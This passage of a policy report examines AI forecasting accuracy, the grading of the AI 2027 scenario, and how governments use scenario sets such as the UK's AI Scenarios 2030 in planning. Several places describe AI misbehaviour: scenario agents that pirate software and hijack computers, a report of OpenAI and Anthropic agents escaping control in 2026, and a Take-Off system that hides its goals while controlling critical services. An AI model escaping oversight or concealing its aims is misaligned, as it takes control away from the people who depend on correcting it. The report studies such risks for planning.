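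His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. A company's staff may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would make the measured horizon shorter. Even so, a planner should not assume that "a 16-hour time horizon" means AI can do two days of an employee's work unsupervised.

### What forecasters got right and wrong

The fullest test so far comes from a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome.

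| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
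| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

The crowd forecast AI's test scores well but was less accurate about its effects outside the laboratory. Its revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. An out-of-date starting point in the survey explains only part of the error.

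The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting on their own, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up, so the largest error was on weapons. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50 percent. Three questions are too few to show that the group forecasts poorly, but they are the part of the survey closest to a threat model.

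The forecasters were an unusual group. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 forecast results on the research-related tests slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily have been chance. Accuracy in forecasting the next year's test results therefore didn't help to identify whose long-range view was right.

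Individual forecasters had similar trouble. Cotra, who came third in the survey, writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of the mistake people usually expect. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of the 50 percent time horizon for the end of 2026 that looked clearly too low by early March.

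The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has also tended to underestimate AI progress. Its median forecast for the best 2026 score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 14 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, though only on one of the test's problem sets. The panel's median forecast for the longest 80 percent time horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by May, and at a doubling time of four months, the longest horizon would pass the panel's figure about two weeks later. Naam gives 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which would mean the panel's forecast for December was already too low in the spring.

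### Marking AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, by contrast, has overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared each prediction with what happened and calculated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted.

That number depends on how the fifteen predictions are averaged. They averaged within categories, such as compute or revenue, and then across the categories, which gave between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging the predictions individually gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the predictions concerned compute, which they consider less informative about capability.

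Some grades for individual predictions are just as sensitive to how they are scored. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The group counted the best actual score as 74.5 percent and called progress surprisingly slow, since only about a fifth of the predicted gain had happened. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's review, noted that a model scored 82 percent that September and called the prediction "remarkably close". The verdicts differ because the review used a slightly later result and compared the score itself with the prediction, while the group compared gains on the date it had named.

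Progress on the 80 percent time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the scenario's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation was behind the scenario, though the graders said in a reply to readers on the blog Second Thoughts that it had since roughly caught up. The grade combined revenue and valuation into one category.

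The scenario scored lowest on the speed-up in AI research, mostly because the AI Futures Project has since lowered its estimate of the starting point. The group wrote the scenario before METR published the trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The group now thinks that its estimate for early 2025 was too high, and that the speed-up reached that level only at the end of the year.

By August 2026, the group estimated that overall progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used about 75 percent. At that rate, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent it would arrive in early 2028. This calculation assumes that the scenario is wrong only about speed. The predictions graded so far cover the years before AI takes over AI research in the scenario, so their accuracy is little evidence of whether the scenario's central acceleration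 will happen. Some of the scenario's political predictions have also been wrong. It had China merging its AI companies' efforts into a national project by mid-2026, which the group concedes did not happen.

### Would the average have won?

If the expert panel predicts progress that is too slow and the fast scenario predicts progress that is too fast, averaging them looks attractive. For the 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026, the panel's median was 3.4 hours, while a central run of the AI 2027 model gives about 120 hours, or three working weeks.

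| Average | Averaged forecast | Beats both forecasts if the truth is between |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, with errors counted in doublings | 20 hours | 8 and 49 hours |
| Simple, with errors counted in hours | 62 hours | 33 and 91 hours |

At a doubling time of four months, the horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May would grow to about 10 hours by the end of December. The geometric average would then be more accurate than both forecasts, but the simple average would be less accurate than the panel's forecast. If progress stalled in May, or if the forecasts were judged by Naam's data on real work, the panel's forecast would be more accurate than either average. A newer version of the AI Futures Project's model converts the same scenario into a horizon of about a year instead of three weeks. With that figure in the averages, the panel's forecast would also be more accurate than either one if the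 horizon reached 10 hours.

This question could go unanswered because of the limits of measurement. The geometric average is more accurate only if the 80 percent horizon exceeds 8 hours, which METR's present tasks probably can't measure reliably. A model with an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours has already pushed METR's measurement of the 50 percent horizon to the limit of those tasks.

On other questions, the survey and AI 2027 erred in the same direction. Both underestimated revenue and overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, so their average could not have been more accurate than the better forecast.

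A few more resolved questions won't settle the matter, partly because the outcomes are not independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five tests tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability. If forecast errors on those tests had a correlation of 0.7, an illustrative figure, the five tests would carry about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. A year in which AI improved faster than expected would make a forecaster who predicted fast progress look good on all five, and a slow year would do the reverse. It can take hundreds of independent outcomes to distinguish pooling methods with similar accuracy, and AI forecasting produces perhaps a dozen a year.

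### How independent are the forecasts?

Surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models are not fully independent methods, although Sarma and colleagues describe them that way. They argue that the methods' shared movement towards earlier dates strengthens the signal, while warning that all of them have significant limitations. Teams in the 2022 tournament cited Cotra's report as a reason for earlier dates, and also noted that people who had thought longest about the subject tended to expect AGI sooner. When forecasters draw on a model in this way, a survey median partly reflects that model, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it appears.

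The leading modellers also read and advise one another. Kokotajlo set his doubling time for uplift at five months, longer than his own reading of the surveys suggested, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion. Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project jointly evaluated the 2025 survey.

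Comments on drafts can remove mistakes, but they haven't made these forecasters agree. Redwood's post gave powerful AI by early 2027 a chance of around 6 percent, while Anthropic was predicting it. But the forecasters rely on the same few measurements, and in November 2026 many forecasts changed at once in response to them. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report on Anthropic the largest influence on their new dates. According to thezvi, many other people re-evaluated their dates because of the same report, though he thinks some should have done so months earlier. If METR overestimated the speed-up, all those forecasts are now too early, and so is their average.

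Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending and other inputs seem to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. They leave open how much of the gain came from AI. Extra spending can speed up progress for a while, but it doesn't compound the way AI improving AI would, so forecasters who attribute the gain to AI will extrapolate it too far.

The task data from OpenAI and Google are probably the most independent evidence available, because they measure success on the companies' own work instead of METR's tasks. Both companies have an interest in how capable their models look, but these figures are much less flattering than the benchmark.

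## How do governments use rival AI scenarios in planning?

The British government gives its departments five scenarios for AI in 2030 instead of a forecast. They come from *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the Government Office for Science wrote with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The office wants departments to use them as a common starting point for long-term plans. The scenarios replace a set that the office developed in 2023 and published in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025).

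### How the office made the first set

The office built the first set of scenarios quickly, in time for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government. It grouped 27 uncertain factors that would matter for the future of AI into five *critical uncertainties*: how capable AI would be, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate.

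For each uncertainty, the office described two extreme outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI would still answer one request at a time under human supervision. At the high end, an early form of AGI would set its own goals and improve itself. With two outcomes for each of five uncertainties, there are 32 possible combinations.

The office shortened the list by comparing every pair of outcomes and removing combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, a technique called *morphological analysis*. Ruling out a single pair, such as high use together with low safety, removes eight of the 32 combinations, so a few judgements can largely determine which ones remain. Thirteen combinations remained. Experts then voted, and the office chose five that it considered diverse and interesting enough.

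The experts chose scenarios for variety, so the number of scenarios in which something happens is not evidence of how likely it is. The office left out any new action by the UK government so that departments could add their own policies and see what changed. Most of the experts thought good outcomes would require new government policies, so the office included no largely favourable future.

### What the 2023 scenarios assumed, and what AI could do by 2026

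| Scenario from 2023 | What AI can do by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Still makes factual mistakes, struggles with tasks of several steps and usually needs close supervision |
| AI "Wild West" | Makes long, convincing videos, clones voices and writes text that nobody can identify as AI-generated |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Automates many specific tasks, including physical ones through robots and vehicles |
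| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Plans and completes long tasks, learns new skills, and sometimes hijacks computers to reach its goal |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Does almost any task without special training and works on one task for days or weeks |

AI overtook the lowest scenario for 2030, AI Disappoints, years early. The Government Office for Science cites METR's finding that the leading systems' time horizon, the length of software task they can complete half the time, grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. These systems still make mistakes, but they do far more than the AI in that scenario, which struggles with several steps in a row. A department that in 2025 treated AI Disappoints as the slowest plausible case for 2030 would already have had to revise it.

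On software, the best systems of 2026 were closer to the most advanced scenario than to the least advanced one. The comparison is loose because METR measures how long a person would need for a task, while the Knife's Edge scenario describes how long the system can keep working. METR's tasks also provide little evidence about robots or work with unclear goals.

The 2023 scenarios included AI agents escaping control but attributed them to the wrong developers. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers release agents after a breakthrough in the late 2020s. The agents pirate software and take over other people's computers because they pursue their goals without regard to the damage. When AI agents did escape control in 2026, they belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their leading models closed. A regulator that used the scenario to decide whom to watch would have focused on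 open-source developers instead of these companies.

The first set also became outdated quickly because the office took so long to publish it. Each scenario listed turning points for 2025, but the set did not come out until April of that year. In the AI Disappoints scenario, investors abandon AI in 2025 and cause a brief financial crisis. In reality, the largest technology firms' capital spending more than doubled between 2023 and 2025.

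### What the 2026 update changed

The update uses rewritten evidence but keeps most of the framework. The first set of scenarios treated how widely firms use AI and how many jobs it replaces as one question. Peer reviewers objected, so the office separated the two, bringing the number of uncertainties to six. It also added a more favourable scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities, and merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off, the successor to Knife's Edge. The table shows the scores in the scenario narratives, on a scale from 1 to 5. A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete and people have wide access to their models.

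| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores are relative to what seemed plausible in 2026, so they are not comparable with the scores from 2023. For example, Open Frontier has a capability score of 1, while its predecessor, AI "Wild West", had a 3. But the AI in Open Frontier is more capable, since it writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity.

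The five scenarios omit some futures that planners should consider. None has highly capable AI that spreads slowly, which is what RAND's economic skeptics expect. The Government Office for Science accepts that this could happen if laws, culture or restricted access hold firms back, but it built the scenarios on the assumption that greater capability generally leads to greater use. The scenarios also never combine the highest capability with secure systems. Knife's Edge has a safety score of 4, and Take-Off has a security score of 1.

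All six scores also change from one scenario to another. If a policy fails in Take-Off, a department can't tell whether the cause was capable AI, insecure AI or hostile relations between countries. Most of the COVID-19 scenarios avoided this problem by varying only two uncertainties at a time. A department could rerun Take-Off with secure systems and everything else unchanged.

The middle scenarios may be slower than the trend they are supposed to continue. AI can complete tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer by 2030 in Augmented Growth and from 2029 in Transformation Economy. Going from a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 to a month of work, or 167 hours, takes 3.8 doublings. The time horizon for software tasks would reach that length in about May 2027 if it doubled every four months, and in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven.

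The office's evidence annex gives a doubling time of about seven months. But the two METR figures the office also quotes, four minutes and 12 hours, are 23 months and 7.5 doublings apart, or about three months per doubling. At the annex's rate, four minutes would have grown to only 39 minutes. The office in effect answers such calculations by saying that its scenarios cover messier work than METR's tasks and draw on more than one source. That is a good reason not to extrapolate one series to all work, but a department concerned with software or cyberattacks should probably treat the middle scenarios as cautious estimates of AI progress.

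### Testing a policy against five futures

The office recommends three exercises. In *backcasting*, a team describes the future it wants and works backwards to the steps that could lead there. In a *shock* exercise, it asks what would happen if a policy failed, a trend stopped or an unexpected event occurred. In a *stress test*, it examines one policy under each scenario. It asks whether the policy still meets its aim, what would help or block it, who would gain or lose, and what the department should start, stop or change now. It then looks for changes that help in several scenarios.

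The hypothetical incident unit shows how a stress test works. As first described, its investigators could access an AI company's systems within hours.

| Scenario | What the unit would face | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Agents delete files and criminals hijack them, but defences contain most of the harm | Perhaps only a small team inside an existing cyber agency |
| Open Frontier | Attackers and rogue systems run on models that anyone can download | Powers over data centres and networks as well as AI companies |
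| Augmented Growth | Developers have improved safety, but nobody can easily confirm that other countries follow the agreed standards | Inspectors and foreign partners |
| Transformation Economy | Two American companies supply most users | An agreement that lets British investigators into their systems |
| Take-Off | The leading system hides its goals and controls critical services | A way to detect problems that nobody reports, and to disconnect the system |

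The unit's main power would be of little use in Open Frontier, where no single company runs the dangerous model. In Transformation Economy, the companies are abroad and Britain has little leverage over them. A ministry that had planned only for an accident at a British company might have spent three years building a unit without the powers it needed.

A department also has to check which policies a scenario already contains. The scenarios are supposed to exclude UK intervention, but in Augmented Growth the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, have agreed international safety standards. If the Foreign Office tested a proposal for such standards in this scenario, it would be assuming part of the proposal's success from the start.

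The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own work, assuming advanced AI and using only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It asked what each would mean for hospitals, social care, patients, staff and inequality, and extended each beyond 2030 to cover more extreme conditions. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, coded the transcripts by theme, and used the results to refine the scenarios.

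This made a general tool relevant to health, but dropping the two slow scenarios removed a useful test. In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 bankrupts many start-ups, and AI agents still need human supervision. A hospital that had cut administrative staff because it expected reliable agents would struggle, especially if its supplier had closed. None of the three scenarios the department kept includes that correction.

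### The OECD's four trajectories

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes four scenarios that range from stalled to accelerated AI progress. It bases them on expert views and a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, and offers them as a baseline for analysing what AI might do and what effects it might have.

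Scenarios organised around the pace of progress make it easier to see what depends on that pace, but they leave users to supply more of the other assumptions, such as who controls the models and whether firms adopt them. The OECD set also includes a scenario in which progress stalls. The British set does not, since AI in its Slow Burn scenario keeps improving until 2028 and progress then only slows. A ministry could use a stall scenario to check whether its policy would still be worth having if AI never became much more capable than it is today.

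The OECD says its work contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In such an assessment, scenarios can separate harms that existing systems could already cause from those that would require further progress. The British update cites the safety report, so agreement among the three documents is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones.

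### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihood for any scenario. It argues that under deep uncertainty people don't even know the range of possible outcomes, and that more data or calculation can't resolve this. The scenarios would also be awkward to weight as they stand because they are not mutually exclusive. The office expects the real future to combine parts of several, so their probabilities need not add up to 100 percent.

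A finance ministry still has to divide a budget. Suppose it can afford only one of two projects, with invented benefits. A retraining scheme is worth 200 unless AI progress takes off, in which case it is worth nothing. A system for disconnecting AI from critical services is worth 900 if progress takes off and nothing otherwise. If p is the chance of a take-off, the disconnection system is the better choice when

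900p > 200(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 18 percent. If officials refuse to discuss p, the number of scenarios may influence their choice instead. Take-Off is one of five scenarios, which suggests 20 percent, but it is also one of three capability trajectories, which suggests 33 percent. Neither figure is evidence about AI.

Readers can also infer probabilities that a report doesn't state. The office says in its key findings that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI, which makes the Open Frontier scenario look less likely than the others. The health department's choice of three scenarios had a similar effect, because planners give no weight to a scenario they drop.

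Sarma and colleagues take a position between these two. They advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to optimise plans around a date. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing how likely it is. The planners choose contingencies that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for. Sarma and colleagues also want more forecasts of what would happen if a given decision were made. Knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening is of limited use to a minister who needs to know whether a particular law would change that chance.

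The defence comparison helps governments choose scenarios, but is less useful for deciding how much to spend on each. A military that prepares for both a conflict over Taiwan and terrorism must still divide its budget between them. Calling a scenario plausible already involves a rough judgement of its probability. Sarma and colleagues recognise a related danger, that people can defend almost any extra spending on safety by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Without some estimate of likelihood, a government has no obvious way to decide when it has spent enough.

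A workable compromise is to give probability ranges to the three capability trajectories, which are mutually exclusive if someone defines their boundaries, and leave the political and economic details as scenarios without probabilities. In the budget example, officials would only need to decide whether the chance of a take-off was clearly above or below 18 percent. If they couldn't, they could look for a project that did well with or without a take-off.

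### How triggers let planners disagree

Two officials who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do if a particular event occurs. In the earlier invented example, a good trigger for tightening limits reduced the cost of response capacity in the fast future from 30 to 20. This widened the range of forecasts for which response capacity has the lowest expected cost, from a 12.5 to 60 percent chance of fast progress to an 11 to 75 percent chance. A sceptic who puts the chance at 15 percent and a colleague who puts it at 70 percent could therefore support the same plan. Without the trigger, the colleague would have wanted strict limits at once.

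False alarms can break this agreement. Suppose the trigger wrongly fires in one out of five slow futures, and the needless limits raise the cost there from 10 to 40. The average cost in a slow future then rises to 16. For the sceptic, the plan's expected cost becomes 16.6, compared with 15 for doing nothing and 13 for response capacity without a trigger. The colleague would still narrowly prefer the plan with the trigger.

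Sarma and colleagues match the evidence to the kind of policy. They say governments should act on security once someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, without waiting for widespread use. Governments can base help for workers on job losses, wages and productivity. Support for research should continue whatever people believe about timelines, because stopping and restarting programmes wastes money. Sarma and colleagues also list developments that bear on the main disputes about AI.

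| What to watch | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Scores on reasoning tests that reward new thinking over memory | Whether current methods can reach AGI |
| Whether more expensive training runs keep producing better models | Whether scaling has diminishing returns |
| The share of AI research that AI does | Whether progress will speed itself up |
| Productivity statistics, and use beyond pilot projects | How quickly AI changes the economy |
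| Tests of skills in cyberattacks, biology and autonomous operation | Whether AI has gone from knowing about dangerous tasks to carrying them out |

The two concrete triggers, AI completing software projects that take several weeks and AI doing more than half of AI research, both need tighter definitions. If AI succeeded half the time on the easily checked software tasks that Redwood Research describes, a sceptic could argue that the first trigger had not been met, because those tasks are unusually easy to verify or because half the time is not good enough. A usable trigger should specify the test, the success rate and who decides whether AI has passed. AI's share of research is even harder to establish, because only the companies can measure it and they may not want rivals or regulators to know.

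Developers have also used their own triggers. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, stricter measures designed for models that could substantially increase the risk of severe misuse. It did so as a precaution, before establishing that its new model had crossed the threshold. People whose AGI forecasts differed by decades could all have accepted this rule, because it depended on what one model might help someone do. The rule's weakness is that Anthropic set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results itself.

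Sarma and colleagues warn against triggers that set off automatic responses. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to challenge it for years, but government policy did not change dramatically afterwards. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their meaning when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances. Sarma and colleagues would therefore use indicators mainly to prompt a reassessment.

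If officials agree only to meet again when a trigger is met, they avoid rash decisions but lose part of the trigger's usefulness, because they will probably have the same argument at that meeting. A government could instead commit in advance to cheap, reversible steps, such as extra tests before a release, and leave expensive or permanent ones to a reassessment with a fixed deadline.

### When the warning comes too late

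A trigger is useful only if it fires early enough for the response to be ready. Suppose a measure must be in place by the time AI can complete tasks of H hours. If it takes L months to prepare and the time horizon doubles every d months, the trigger has to fire at

H / 2^(L/d) hours

If the government wants to be ready for AI that can do a year of work, or 2,000 hours, the triggers are as follows.

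| Time needed to prepare | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,500 hours | 1,200 hours |
| 1 year | 610 hours | 250 hours |
| 3 years | 57 hours | 4 hours |

The incident unit takes three years to build. At the faster pace, the government should have started when AI could do four-hour tasks, and by February 2026 AI could already do 12-hour ones. At either pace, a government that waited until AI could complete projects of several weeks would start building the unit far too late. Every other trigger in the table is above 16 hours, where METR's measurements become unreliable.

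Sarma and colleagues see the same problem in economic policy. Governments can wait for job losses before paying workers more support, but they need years to pass laws, set money aside and create retraining places. If AI automates many office jobs at the same time, there may also be no comparable jobs to retrain for. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to start immediately, prioritize actions they can carry out quickly, and replace annual assessments with much more frequent monitoring.

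Triggers suit measures that a government can prepare in advance and switch on quickly, such as tighter release rules or emergency payments. Hiring engineers, passing laws and arranging access to companies' models are slow, so that work has to start before the trigger is met. If take-off is very fast, even a prepared response might fail, which gives planners who take that possibility seriously a reason to accept some limits now.

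### Building capacities that work in several scenarios

Planners can list the things a government might need to do in an emergency and ask in which scenarios each would help, rather than asking which scenario will happen. Defence planners call this *capability-based planning*, where "capabilities" means the government's, not the AI's.

The capacity to run hospitals, payments and power grids for a few days without AI would help in four of the scenarios. In Open Frontier, rogue systems cause outages and foreign attackers disrupt infrastructure. In Augmented Growth, many workers depend so heavily on AI that they struggle when it fails. In Transformation Economy, payment systems contain AI, which makes cyberattacks more damaging. In Take-Off, a system with hidden goals controls critical services, so manual backup would work only if people could still disconnect the AI. Backup would help less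 in a fifth scenario, Slow Burn, where defences stop most serious attacks.

An agreement for access to American companies' systems would be useful in fewer scenarios. It would matter most in Transformation Economy and perhaps in Take-Off, but would do little about the downloadable models in Open Frontier. A planner who ranked measures by the number of scenarios they help in would therefore put manual backup first.

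Counting the scenarios in which a capacity helps is only a first step, because it ignores cost and severity. A capacity that helps slightly in five scenarios may be worth less than one that prevents a disaster in a single scenario. Counting also favors vague capacities. "More technical expertise" would help in every scenario, but a budget has to specify how many engineers a ministry will hire and what they will be able to do. The method works better if planners describe each capacity precisely enough to test it, for example by switching off a hospital's AI for a day and measuring how many appointments the hospital misses.

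The result still depends on the list of scenarios. Manual backup looks good against the British set partly because AI is widely used in most of those scenarios. If capable AI spread slowly, hospitals would have less to back up. Planners should therefore add at least one scenario in which their favourite capacity could look like a waste of money.

### Do scenario exercises change decisions?

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its scenarios to test policies. This shows demand for the scenarios, but not that using them changed policy. The office's most detailed example, the health department's case study, explains how the department built and checked its scenarios but names no policy that it changed as a result.

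Scenarios can influence what people think, though not always usefully. In 2023 the Government Office for Science commissioned workshops in which 32 members of the public discussed AI before and after exploring its first five scenarios. They agreed that safety mattered most, and found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. The office thinks its scenarios probably contributed to this, because it had designed them to highlight problems. But participants had already expressed more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios. No comparison group read a more favourable set, so the workshops can't show how much the scenarios changed anyone's view.

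The 2024 wargames suggest that a scenario's assumptions can change what people recommend, but they don't show that anyone's advice improved.

A better test would randomly assign some policy teams to use several scenarios and others to use one forecast, with the same budget, deadline and evidence. Independent judges would then estimate each team's planning error in futures that neither group had seen. Judging the plans only in the scenarios from the exercise would favour the teams that had studied them and hide any weakness those scenarios shared. The first tests of interest-rate rules across several models had this second fault.

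Departments could collect weaker evidence now. Before and after an exercise, a team would write down its preferred policy, its budget and the event that would make it change course. It would also record which scenario caused each change. Some changes would come from the discussion or the passage of time, so this record can't replace a comparison group. But reviewers could check whether the changes had helped once they knew how AI had developed.
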